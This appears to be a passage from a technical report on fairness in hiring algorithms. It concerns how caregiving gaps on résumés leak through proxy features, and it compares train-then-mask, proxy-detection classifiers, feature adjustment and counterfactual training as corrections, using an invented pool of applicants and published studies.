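A model may be able to identify a trait when asked without using it to score candidates. Chen and Xiao tested for both. When their models scored the same résumés for suitability, minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. When the models had to pick a winner from each pair of résumés, the results suggested severe discrimination, with a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 against an Anglo comparator. That disparity vanished once the models could declare a tie, which most did at least 94% of the time. However, the scoring test was not very sensitive, and most models shortlisted every candidate.

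Mohammadi and colleagues also found that replacing the names on CVs had little effect. It moved scores by about 0.6 points out of 100, compared with 0.5 for changing the phone number.

*Small Changes, Big Impact*, by contrast, found that when models scored résumés individually, those with clues typical of men ranked above those with clues typical of women in all four ethnic groups. This does not prove that the models inferred sex and acted on it. They may have scored résumés higher for listing a robotics club, regardless of the applicant's sex.

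The distinction between recovering a gap and penalizing it matters less for a model fitted to biased callbacks, because such a model can penalize carers without identifying them. If people with short experience received fewer callbacks because many of them had gaps, the fitting procedure will put a negative weight on short experience. In the invented pool, that weight recovers the penalty, so the surviving share measures recovery and its effect on scores together. A language-model screener that has not learned from the employer's decisions may recover the gap without penalizing it, so an auditor has to test its scores directly.

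Software that ignores time and continuity of employment has less opportunity to learn a penalty for gaps. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) examines one such system, which compares skills and experience with a vacancy, and finds no way for an irregular career to lower the match. A recruiter or client who reads the CV afterwards can still object to the gap.

### Training with the gap, predicting without it

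A better option for fitted models starts with keeping the gap in the training data. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, the economists Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed a method that removes proxy effects while losing less accuracy than banning every contentious variable would. They illustrated it with data from a US programme that predicts which unemployed people are likely to need help finding work.

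To apply the method to hiring, the developer first trains the model with the gap included, so that the model assigns the penalty to the gap and not to features correlated with it. When the model scores new applicants, the developer sets the gap to the same value for everyone.

In the invented pool, the first step gives the gap a weight that reproduces the 10-point penalty. It gives the experience signal a weight of zero, because the signal made no difference once the gap was known. Setting the gap to "none" for everyone then produces a prediction of 15% for all 1,000 applicants, which removes the whole penalty. The 88 people who had the signal without a gap no longer lose anything.

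An employer that made 138 callbacks in the past may not want to make 150. It can raise its cutoff or average each applicant's predictions with and without a gap. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* describes a version that calculates each person's price under every value of the trait and averages the results, using the same weights for everyone. With a weight of 12% on having a gap and 88% on not having one, every applicant in the pool gets a 13.8% predicted chance of a callback.

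The advantage over deletion is clearer when experience itself matters to employers. Suppose short experience lowers an applicant's chances by 3 points, on top of the 10-point penalty for a gap. A model trained without the gap penalises short experience by 8.4 points, because it cannot separate the two effects. A model trained with the gap correctly estimates the penalty at 3 points, and this estimate stays the same after the developer neutralises the gap.

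People with gaps would then still score 2.4 points lower on average, because more of them have short experience. Whether that is acceptable depends on why their experience is short. An applicant may have spent an extra year out of work because earlier employers rejected her over the gap. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (2019) argues that an input shaped by discrimination in this way needs the same kind of correction as the outcome.

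Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, call a similar procedure "train then mask". They also detect proxies by comparing two people with the same status, such as two applicants without gaps. If the full model ranks them equally but the model trained without the trait does not, this suggests that other features are standing in for the trait. In the invented pool, deleting the gap from the data causes this unequal ranking for the 88 applicants without gaps who show the signal.

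They tested the procedure on income, credit and reoffending data. With linear models, it produced less discrimination than either the full model or one trained without the sensitive feature. Accuracy fell slightly, for example from 82.6% to 82.4% on the income data, where giving everyone the same answer would score 75.6%.

Yang and Dobbie proposed two related solutions for race and tested them on decisions about whether to detain New York City defendants before trial. One includes race in the training data and then neutralises it. The other fits the model only to white defendants and applies it to everyone. Both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms.

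In hiring, their second solution would mean fitting the model only to applicants without gaps. In the invented pool, that also gives everyone 15%. This is consistent with Ceccon and colleagues' finding that a group with biased labels often fared slightly better when it was left out of the training data.

### When the alternative fails

Training with the gap works only if the data record it. Suppose that software reading old résumés caught only 60 of the 120 gaps in the pool, while recruiters saw and penalised all of them. The data would then show the other 60 people as applicants without gaps who had unexpectedly poor results, and the experience signal partly predicts those results. Even with the gap set to "none", a model that fits the data closely predicts 11.2% for applicants with the signal and 14.9% for the rest. About 3 points of the penalty remain, not much less than the 4.3 points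 that remain after deletion.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) describes a similar problem in insurance, where using inferred race instead of actual race biases the estimated disparity. An employer would have to go back through past applications and record each gap as recruiters saw it, including the stated reason. If employers penalise childcare gaps more than layoff gaps, as in Weisshaar's experiment, a single yes-or-no field for gaps will miss part of the childcare penalty, and the model can learn that part from other features.

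A model can also have too much information about the gap. If the data include the exact length of the gap, total experience and years since graduation, any one of them can be calculated from the other two. The fitting procedure then can't isolate which one employers were reacting to and may spread the penalty across all three, so neutralising the gap removes only the part assigned to it. The developer would need to drop either total experience or years since graduation, or use outside evidence about the size of the penalty.

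Interactions cause a different problem. Suppose employers penalise gaps by 10 points for women and not at all for men. A linear model with one weight for gaps and one for sex cannot represent this, so it assigns a penalty of about 8 points to the gap and another 0.7 points to being a woman. After the developer sets the gap to "none", every woman still loses 0.7 points, including those who never took a break. A separate weight for women's gaps would fix this case, but the developer has to know to include it.

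Even a model that captures an interaction correctly can produce odd results when the developer sets everyone's gap to "none". A refresher course may help someone returning to work but look slightly worrying on the résumé of someone who never left, so the model will count the course against the returner. Ghili and colleagues prove their guarantee only for models in which the sensitive feature does not change how the other features rank people within a group. Their procedure still reduced discrimination in a neural network with three hidden layers, which did not meet that condition, but more proxying remained than in the linear model.

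The method also neutralises only the features the developer chooses. If employers called back fewer women regardless of gaps, the model would keep that bias until the developer neutralised sex too, which requires a record of applicants' sex.

An employer using a general-purpose language model cannot carry out the first step, because it did not fit the model to a table of callbacks and cannot find a weight for gaps to switch off. Setting the gap to "none" would mean rewriting each résumé before the model reads it, which is the same as deleting the gap. An employer that fine-tunes a language model on its own decisions could leave gaps visible during training and hide them when scoring. But these models combine features in far more complicated ways than a linear regression, so there is no guarantee that the model would tie the penalty to the gap alone.

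## Checking what the remaining features reveal

After a developer deletes the gap from the data, how much of the penalty returns depends on how well the remaining features predict the gap, as the surviving-share formula shows. The developer can measure how well they predict it before using the hiring model on anyone, by training a second model to guess from those features which applicants have a gap.

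### Predicting the gap from everything else

The second model, called a classifier, needs past applications in which someone has recorded the gaps. The developer removes the gap from the classifier's inputs, trains it on most of the applications to predict the gap, and tests it on the rest. All of one person's applications should be on the same side of that split, because otherwise the classifier can do well by recognising the person. Leininger and colleagues did this with their German résumés, keeping all 40 versions of each profile together. The developer then repeats the process to predict sex.

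The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen applicant with a gap higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing produces 0.5 and perfect recovery produces 1. In the invented pool of 1,000 applicants, the experience signal (fewer years of experience than years since graduation) has an AUC of 0.90 for the gap but only 0.56 for sex. A developer who tested only for sex would conclude that the signal reveals very little.

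The next step is to find out which features reveal the protected trait. Ceccon and colleagues deleted the feature most closely correlated with the trait, trained a new classifier to predict the trait from the remaining features, and repeated this until the classifier did no better than chance. As the classifier's AUC fell, biased labels harmed fairness less.

Résumé text is harder to clean than a table of features. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) used 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US IT firms. They paired men and women who had the same degree and field of study, similar skills, and no more than two years' difference in experience. This stopped the classifier from relying on the different jobs men and women do, but the classifier still predicted applicants' sex with an AUC of 0.85.

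Deleting names, hobbies and words such as "waitress" lowered the AUC to 0.75 for a classifier that predicted gender from word counts alone. A more capable language model given the same text reached 0.82, so testing with a weak classifier can underestimate how much gender information remains in résumés. The words that indicated a woman included "mom" and "preschool", and "married" indicated a man.

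Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted the words that were most predictive of sex. The sex classifier's AUC was 0.72 after 10,000 deletions and 0.54 after 40,000. They also trained a screening model to predict callbacks, and it lost no accuracy until the AUC for sex had fallen to about 0.7. However, they didn't retrain the sex classifier after each round of deletions, and a new one might have found clues in the words that remained. It is also unclear how much the later loss of accuracy matters, because they measured accuracy against recruiters' decisions. If the recruiters were biased, a less accurate model may have reproduced less of their bias.

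A classifier that uses every feature can also pick up combinations that a feature-by-feature review would miss. One is the experience signal, which depends on both graduation year and years worked, and another is in Sonna and Grastien's car-loan example. Training separate classifiers on small groups of related fields, such as education and job dates, helps identify the combination responsible.

### A threshold for single features

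A developer with hundreds of features needs a rule for choosing which to investigate first. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes one for lending. Sharma works at Upstart, an American lending company that funded the research and has patents pending on the methods.

The test turns proxy capacity, the concept set out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), into a number. It divides a feature's values into regions, such as ten bands of years of experience, and finds the region where members of the group are most concentrated. If their share of that region reaches a threshold *T*, the test flags the feature:

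*T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π)

Here π is the group's base rate, or its share of all applicants. *B*, the strength of evidence required, is how many times more likely group members must be than other applicants to fall in that region.

The formula adjusts the threshold for the size of the group, because proxies for small groups would almost never reach a fixed threshold of 95%. To reach it, a feature would need a *B* of 19 for a group that makes up half the applicants, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%.

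In the invented pool, the experience signal appears in 90% of applicants with a gap and 10% of the others, so its *B* for the gap is 9. It appears in 130 of the 500 women and 66 of the 500 men, so its *B* for sex is only about 2:

| Group | Base rate | Share of applicants with the signal | *B* | Threshold if *B* = 3 | Threshold if *B* = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with a gap | 12% | 55% | 9 | 29% | 72% |
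| Women | 50% | 66% | 2 | 75% | 95% |

The signal is a weaker clue to sex than to the gap because most women have no gap. If the developer requires a *B* of 3, the test flags the signal as a stand-in for the gap but not for sex. A review that covers only legally protected traits would therefore keep the signal, and the model would again penalize gaps by using it.

Sharma sets *B* to 3 in one example and 19 in most of the others, and leaves the choice to the developer. At 19, the signal for gaps also passes the test, even though that signal alone lets 43% of the penalty through. Sharma suggests choosing *B* based on features that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores in lending. That could be a poor guide in hiring, where reviewers probably accept experience most readily.

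The test's main advantage is that it searches for the part of a feature's range that reveals the most about group membership, instead of averaging over the whole range. In one of Sharma's simulations, a feature's correlation with group membership was only 0.02, but the group made up about 91% of the records in one narrow band in the middle of the feature's range, compared with 20% overall. Age could behave like this in hiring. If current caregiving gaps are concentrated among applicants in their mid-thirties, age may barely correlate with having a gap.

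Rare features can also strongly affect a few people. Suppose 12 people in the pool mention a programme for returning parents, all 12 have a gap, and the résumés contain no other clue. Deleting the gap leaves only 9% of the average penalty, but all of that remainder falls on those 12 people.

Small regions can also look revealing by chance, so Sharma recommends comparing the threshold with the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the observed share. Incomplete records make features look less revealing than they are. If the employer's data omit a random half of the pool's gaps, the measured *B* of the experience signal falls from 9 to about 6. Sharma describes how to lower the threshold to allow for uncertain labels.

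### Adjusting a feature instead of deleting it

Deleting a flagged feature may remove useful information. Sharma gives the example of a lender that uses the length of a person's credit history, which helps predict repayment but also reveals age. The lender could cap the feature's values so that they no longer identify older people. An employer could similarly count anything above five years of experience as "five or more".

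Sharma's general method automates this. Another trained model, the adjuster, uses the features that passed the test to calculate a correction for each person, then adds it to the flagged feature. Training rewards the adjuster for lowering the group's share of the most revealing region and penalises large corrections. The method needs data on group membership only during training.

On simulated data, the method lowered the group's highest share by 35% to 72%, and every flagged feature then passed the test. When a flagged feature strongly predicted the outcome, its adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy the original had added.

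Sharma also tried the method on a model that used Californian census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The test flagged education because people recorded as "some other race" made up about 29% of those without a high-school diploma, compared with 12% overall. Deleting education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Three adjusted versions of education avoided 51% to 89% of that loss while lowering the group's highest share to between 14% and 24%. Adding random noise to education instead removed nearly all of its predictive value before lowering the share by a similar amount.

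Sharma acknowledges that the framework covers only single features, and that several features can each pass the test but together reveal the group. In the invented pool, two independent signals, each with a *B* of 9, would both pass at a required *B* of 19, but 92% of the applicants who show both have a gap.

Using the adjuster to stop a penalty from returning has a more basic problem. It calculates the correction from features that the hiring model also receives, so a flexible enough model could learn to subtract the correction and recover the original feature. Together, the adjusted feature and the others contain exactly as much information about the gap as before the adjustment, so the same share of the penalty would return in the best-fitting model. This may be one reason adjusted features keep so much of their accuracy.

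Capping experience at five years doesn't have this flaw, because the model cannot recover the discarded information unless another field supplies it. A cap is also much easier to explain to an applicant than a correction that turns ten years of experience into eight because of other details on the résumé. Whichever method the developer uses, they should then retrain the classifier on all the features together.

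### Deciding what to keep

Developers can remove hobbies that reveal sex and have no bearing on the job, and they can keep features that reveal almost nothing. The decision is harder for features that reveal a caregiving gap and may also matter to the job.

Past callbacks are a bad way to judge whether a feature matters. The experience signal looks useful in the invented pool, but it has no predictive value once the gap is known. It would be a proxy under a US Federal Reserve definition that Sharma describes, because it predicts the outcome only through its association with the group. Sharma's test doesn't use the outcome, so it can't separate such proxies from features that predict the outcome in other ways. A developer can use the test to find revealing features and then check whether each one still predicts good work among people with the same gap status.

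### Separating qualifications from proxies

When a model scores men and women differently, the difference may come from qualifications, such as education, or from clues to sex, such as names. A path-specific effect is the part of the difference that comes through one of these routes. To estimate the part due to qualifications, researchers ask how women's average score would change if the women had the education and experience of otherwise similar men but nothing else about them changed.

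Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, applied this idea to language models. They created 60,884 fictitious résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers, using US survey data so that education and experience varied with sex, race and age roughly as they do among real workers. Eight models then scored résumés from 0 to 100, four reading text and four reading images. The researchers divided the total effect of sex or race into three parts:

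total effect = effect through qualifications + effect through proxies + direct effect

They counted education and years of experience as qualifications, and names and home states as proxies. The direct effect is whatever neither qualifications nor proxies account for. Of the 80 tests in which résumés did not state the applicant's sex or race or include a photograph, 49 showed a statistically significant direct effect. Of those 49 tests, 26 concerned sex, and the direct effect favoured men in 15 and women in 11.

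The word "direct" is somewhat misleading here, since a model that sees only a résumé can respond to sex only through details in the résumé. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models inferred sex or race from details such as names and education. But an effect that depends on names should count as a proxy effect under their own definitions.

Yu and colleagues' simplifications may explain part of the result. They grouped states into four regions and education into three levels, and sorted first names by whether they were typically male, typically female or neutral. The effects of differences within these groups may have been counted as direct effects. Because few men have typically female names, it is hard to separate the effect of a name from the effect of sex. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored accountants, for example, the estimated direct effect favoured men by 5.3 points and the proxy effect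 favoured women by 6.2. The researchers have not yet checked whether their method recovers a bias deliberately built into a model.

The 49 cases are therefore reasonable evidence that sex and race still affect scores when they are left off a résumé, but weaker evidence about how.

The division is still useful because effects can cancel out. These are the results for sex when the four text models scored software developers, with positive numbers favouring men:

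| Model | Total | Qualifications | Proxies | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.2 | +2.8 | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.2 | +1.4 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | +1.6 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.7 | +2.7 | −2.5 | +0.5 |

An audit that compared only average scores would find no difference between men and women for GPT-4o-mini. In the breakdown, women lost 1.6 points through education and experience and gained about as much in other ways. All four models are small and date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

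### Whether experience is a qualification or a proxy

Women's loss through the qualifications route looks legitimate only because *PopResume* counts years of experience as a qualification. Caregiving gaps reduce experience, but the dataset has no separate variable for them. If a model marks down a mother because three years at home left her with less experience, the analysis attributes the loss to her qualifications. Yu and colleagues say their categories are one plausible choice and that others are possible.

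*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) applies an explicit rule of this kind. Users can declare a variable a business necessity, the legal term for a justification based on the needs of the job, and the method then does not correct any causal path that passes through that variable. For example, sex affects who takes time out to provide care, time out reduces experience, and less experience lowers the score. If users declare experience a business necessity, the method leaves this whole chain uncorrected.

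The exemption also covers any weight the model gives to experience. In an earlier version of the invented pool, short experience by itself lowered an applicant's chances by 3 points, but a model trained without the gap feature penalised it by 8.4 points. A path analysis that treats experience as a qualification would accept all 8.4 points, although 5.4 of them come from the penalty for gaps. An employer therefore has to justify how much weight the model gives to experience, as well as the decision to use it.

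*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who recognised that criteria that are "genuinely relevant" to a decision can also be "reliable proxies for class membership". They concluded that the only way to be sure of not disadvantaging protected groups is to accept less accurate decisions. This is a real drawback if the model predicts how well people do the job, but if it predicts callbacks from employers who penalised gaps, some of the accuracy is lost only because the model no longer reproduces that penalty.

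"Experience" can also mean several things, and they affect carers differently. Four people with similar degrees apply for the same job at the end of 2026:

| Applicant | Years worked | Total experience | Worked in last five years | Time out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 2014–2026 | 12 years | 5 years | None |
| Past gap | 2014–2018, 2021–2026 | 9 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| Current gap | 2014–2023 | 9 years | 2 years | 3 years |
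| Later graduate | 2017–2026 | 9 years | 5 years | None |

A model that counts total experience ranks both carers below the applicant without a gap, but level with the later graduate, who has also worked for nine years. To justify this ranking, an employer would need evidence that people with twelve years' experience do the job better than people with nine. Evidence that nine years are better than one would not be enough. If performance stops improving after five years, the employer should cap experience at five, which would make all four applicants equal.

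Counting recent experience affects only the applicant with a current gap. Doing so makes sense if skills fade or the work changes quickly, but the employer should be able to show that people returning after two or three years perform worse, and for how long. If they catch up after a month of training, a large penalty is hard to defend. A test of current skills would address the concern directly and would also identify people whose skills had faded while they were employed.

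Continuity is the hardest to justify. The applicant with a past gap and the later graduate have the same total and recent experience, so a model that prefers the later graduate is penalising the gap itself. An employer would need to show that people who once took time out do worse work than colleagues with equal total and recent experience, after allowing for age. As *BiasLab* notes, published research does not settle this, so the employer would have to produce the evidence itself. Supervisors' ratings would be doubtful evidence, because a supervisor who knows about the gap may hold it against the employee. Measures of output would be better in jobs where output can be measured.

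An employer without such evidence can leave out employment continuity, count total experience only up to what the job requires, and test current skills. Leaving out continuity means removing the dates that would let the model calculate it, then rerunning the classifier to see whether it can still detect the gap.

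## Training on counterfactual résumés

A developer can train the model to give a résumé the same score with and without clues to a caregiving gap, rather than remove those clues from the data. The training examples are counterfactual pairs, like those an auditor uses to test a finished model.

### Counterfactual fairness

The theory behind this approach comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group:

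P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here *A* is the trait, *X* is everything else on record, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the model would have made if the trait had been a′. Both sides of the equation describe the same actual person, who has trait a and features x.

Constructing a counterfactual résumé without a caregiving gap requires a causal model, a set of equations for how the gap affects everything else about an applicant. The analyst first uses the original résumé to estimate whatever the gap did not affect, such as ability, then removes the gap and recalculates everything it did affect, including years of experience.

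A model is certain to meet the definition if it uses only features that the gap doesn't affect. It could use a degree finished before the gap, but not total experience or the latest job title, so an employer would have little information left for judging applicants.

Kusner and colleagues faced the same problem when they predicted first-year grades for 21,790 American law students, because they believed that race and sex affected both test scores and earlier grades. In one version, they worked out how much of each score race and sex predicted, subtracted it, and based their predictions only on the remainder. That version's typical prediction error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex.

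An employer could treat experience the same way. If applicants with gaps average 8 years of experience and those without gaps average 11, a carer with a gap and 9 years of experience would count as one year above their group's average, as would an applicant with no gap and 12 years.

### Extra copies and pair losses

Developers rarely build a full causal model of their applicants. Two simpler methods work directly on the text or the table of features.

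Counterfactual augmentation adds altered copies of past applications to the training data. For each application, the developer writes a version with the caregiving gap added or removed and gives it the same label as the original, so a copy of a rejected application is also labeled a rejection.

A pair loss changes what the training procedure tries to minimise:

loss = prediction error + λ × |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)|

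Here *f*(*x*) is the score of the original, *f*(*x*′) is the score of the copy, and λ sets how heavily training penalises a difference between them. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, introduced a version that compares scores before the model converts them to probabilities. The penalty needs no label for the copy, so a developer could also apply it to résumés that no employer has judged.

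With either method, the developer has to decide what to change in each copy. A language model can write the copies, but it needs precise instructions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looks for biases that models fail to mention, prompted a language model to adjust years and roles when varying experience and to keep everything else as similar as possible. For a caregiving gap, those instructions don't make clear whether experience should change too or stay the same.

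Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that a language model may accidentally alter how qualified a candidate looks while changing a demographic detail. They therefore generate a neutral résumé first and make one change at a time. Such accidents matter even more in training than in an audit, because if the language model tends to drop a certificate whenever it adds a gap, the hiring model will learn that certificates don't matter.

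Filling a gap in a résumé also requires guesswork. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows that a model trained on counterfactual copies may not learn to ignore the intended trait if a machine made the copies by guessing the most likely context. A language model that invents two years of work to fill a mother's caregiving gap will probably choose a typical job for someone like her, and that job may reveal her sex.

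### How the choice of edit changes the result

The effect of training on counterfactual résumés depends heavily on how the résumés are edited, as the invented pool of 1,000 applicants shows. The experience signal in that pool is having fewer years of experience than years since graduation.

Suppose the developer copies every résumé and changes only the line that states the break. Among the 2,000 résumés, that line is now equally common on successful and unsuccessful applications, whatever the applicant's experience, so it predicts nothing. The model learns to ignore the line and relies on the experience signal, as it would if the developer had deleted the gap. The same 4.3 points of the penalty remain. A pair loss with a large λ gives the same result.

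Suppose each copy adds or removes the experience signal along with the gap. Training with a pair loss and a large λ then makes the model predict 13.8% for all 1,000 applicants, which eliminates the penalty. Augmentation removes most of the penalty but can leave 0.8 points, because the 12 people who have a gap but no signal resemble none of the copies, and a flexible model still predicts 5% for them. Adding copies with every combination of gap and signal would fix this.

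The price is that the model can no longer use experience at all. Take the earlier variant of the pool, in which short experience itself costs applicants 3 points. Changing only the line makes the model penalise short experience far too heavily, and changing both makes it ignore experience completely:

| Copies used in training | Points lost for short experience | People with gaps compared with others, on average |
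|---|---|---|
| Gap line changed | 8.4 | 6.7 points lower |
| Gap line and experience changed | 0 | Equal |
| Gap line added to résumés without gaps; originals with gaps left out | 3.0 | 2.4 points lower |

The method in the last row avoids both errors by copying only the 880 résumés without gaps. A copy of a résumé with a gap may keep a rejection that happened only because of the gap, but none of these 880 was rejected for that reason. If the developer adds a gap line to the copies and leaves the 120 original résumés with gaps out of training, the model learns the true 3-point effect of experience and that the gap line has no effect.

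Training on counterfactual résumés is similar to Yang and Dobbie's idea of fitting a model only to the group that decision-makers did not penalise. With either method, part of the penalty returns if the records miss some caregiving gaps.

### Whether she should have two more years of experience

Take a woman who graduated in 2014, worked until 2022, cared for a child for two years, and has worked since 2024. At the end of 2026 she has ten years of experience. There are at least three candidates for the same applicant without the caregiving gap:

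| Counterpart | Work history | Experience | Effect of training for equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept working | 2014–2026 | 12 years | The two lost years stop counting |
| Graduated later | 2016–2026 | 10 years | Only the interruption stops counting |
| Laid off for two years | 2014–2022, 2024–2026 | 10 years | Only the reason for the gap stops counting |

Kusner and colleagues' definition suggests using the résumé the applicant would have had without the gap. If she missed two years of work to care for a child, that résumé would show twelve years of experience instead of ten. Training the model to score both résumés the same compensates her for the lost years.

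An employer could reasonably object that it is hiring partly for experience, and that an applicant with twelve years of it is a different applicant. Kusner and colleagues allow for this with a path-specific version of their definition, in which some effects of the trait are legitimate. The employer would then use the counterpart who graduated later and treat the two years as a real difference in qualifications. But that counterpart is two years younger, so the pair also trains the model to ignore a small difference in age.

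*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the general point that someone has to choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. If an applicant has a two-year caregiving gap, a counterfactual résumé without the gap can preserve her age or her years of experience, but not both, and closeness doesn't determine which to choose. She might also have changed careers, earned a promotion or lost her job in those two years.

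An employer could train on both of the first two counterparts, one with twelve years of experience and one with ten. The model must then score both the same as the applicant, and therefore the same as each other, so it can give no weight to experience between ten and twelve years. This amounts to capping experience at ten years. If the job needs only five years and the employer already caps experience there, all the counterparts count as equally experienced, so it hardly matters which ones the employer uses.

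Developers also have to choose which traits to include. Kusner and colleagues argue that a list of protected traits should usually include the causes of those traits. Sex affects who takes caregiving gaps, so a developer who follows this advice would also make résumé pairs that vary the applicant's sex.

### Whether anyone can check the causal model

Causal models of this kind involve claims that no experiment can fully test. Suppose researchers could assign caregiving gaps at random and found that a gap lowered scores on a skills test by 5 points on average. That average would result if everyone lost 5 points, or if half lost 10 and half lost nothing. The two possibilities imply different scores for a particular woman without her gap, and nobody can observe her both with and without it.

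Kusner and colleagues accept this, writing that such assumptions are "in general unfalsifiable" even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. They reply that developers should treat a causal model as a conjecture and revise it when new evidence contradicts it. Where experts disagree, a developer can train one predictor to be approximately fair under several competing models at once. They also warn that replacing individual counterfactuals with a rule about average effects would allow a model to treat half of a group much worse and the other half much better.

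The reply is reasonable, though several competing models can all be wrong. Employers can make a more modest claim about hiring. Garg and colleagues point out that they change words in a text, not anyone's identity, so it is clear exactly what they changed. An employer can likewise verify that a score stays the same when particular lines and dates change. It doesn't need to claim that the edited résumé describes the life the applicant would have had, which it couldn't verify.

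*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that the causal modeling adds little. It proves that any algorithm meeting Kusner and colleagues' definition also selects equal shares of each group, and that any algorithm selecting equal shares needs only a trivial change to meet the definition. Two simple methods also beat three existing counterfactual algorithms on several datasets. But the equivalence is doubtful for caregiving gaps, because it depends on the groups being alike apart from the effects of the trait, which is more plausible for sex at birth than for a decision to leave work. For example, if people in lower-paid jobs leave work more often, a model could treat every individual the same with or without a gap and still select a smaller share of the people who have one.

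### Clues that were missing from training

Real applicants describe caregiving in countless ways, and no set of pairs will cover them all. Garg and colleagues tested this problem on software that detects toxic comments. Their original model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They trained new models on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity terms to make pairs and holding back another 12. The table shows the average difference in predicted probability when they swapped one term for another in non-toxic comments:

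| Method | Terms used in training | Held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Same marker in place of every term | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Pair loss, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Pair loss, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

The stronger pair loss removed about 99% of the difference for terms used in training, but only about a sixth for terms left out of training. The average similarity between the model's internal representations of identity terms rose from 0.25 to 0.87. The model seems to have learnt mainly that certain words are interchangeable. A hiring model trained on "stay-at-home mother" could similarly still penalise "looked after my father full time".

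Overall accuracy barely changed, but the pair loss made the model miss more toxic comments. With λ at 5, among toxic comments containing identity terms, it missed 83 that the uncorrected model had caught and caught 20 that the uncorrected model had missed. In 27 of the 83, swapping the term changed how toxic the comment was. Similarly, if a nurse must have practised recently to keep a licence, a long current gap may make an applicant ineligible, so two otherwise identical résumés with and without that gap should not score the same.

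An employer can leave such pairs out of training, but the model may still learn to treat the two versions alike. When Garg and colleagues applied the pair loss only to non-toxic comments, their model also stopped distinguishing between the terms in toxic ones. An employer that exempts nursing jobs would therefore have to check that the exemption worked.

Using more varied edits might help a model handle unfamiliar clues. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using pairs in which a small edit changed the right answer. A model trained on edits that inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions, while a model trained on ordinary examples scored 74.9%. On edits involving negation, the first model scored only 55.0% and the second scored 69.3%. Training on more kinds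 of edit, with the same number of examples, improved accuracy on a different dataset. Résumé pairs have the opposite purpose, which is to teach a model what to ignore, but in both cases the model learns only from what the edits vary.

### Fine-tuning for fairness

Experiments on decision models show modest gains from augmentation. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2026) copied each record in standard datasets on employment, income and credit risk, flipping the person's gender and adjusting related details to match. With logistic regression, the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions fell from 21.5 to 14.2 percentage points on the employment data, but rose slightly for income, from 32.6 to 33.3 points, and for credit, from 9.5 to 9.8. The employment data record whether people have a job, not whether an employer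 chose them.

They also fine-tuned three small language models to make the same predictions. On the income data, augmentation reduced the difference for Phi-3 from 34.2 to 30.9 points but did not change it for Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2. Across all the datasets and language models, only the improvement in equalised odds, which compares men's and women's error rates, was statistically significant.

Their own method changes the language model before anyone trains it for a particular decision. They fine-tuned each model on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. One term in the loss penalises any difference in probability between the two answers, much like a pair loss. They then tested the models on two other collections of questions, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, which cover other social situations and signal gender in other ways,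 such as through names and pronouns. The figures are the difference in probability between the stereotyped answer and its opposite, before and after fine-tuning:

| Model | Questions like those in training | CrowS-Pairs | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.616 → 0.427 | 0.360 → 0.225 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.654 → 0.488 | 0.621 → 0.328 |
| Phi-3 | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.631 → 0.600 | 0.519 → 0.469 |

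Some of the benefit carried over to unfamiliar clues, though for Phi-3 that benefit was very small. This is more encouraging than the toxicity results. The effect on actual predictions was also small. For Llama, the difference between men and women fell from 30.8 to 30.3 points on the income data but rose from 5.0 to 11.8 on the credit data. Still, the overall improvement across models and datasets was statistically significant.

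Without the term that compares the two answers, Gemma's bias reversed, and the probability it gave the stereotyped answer fell from 81% to almost zero. A developer could cause a similar reversal by training a model to favour résumés with gaps rather than to score both versions equally.

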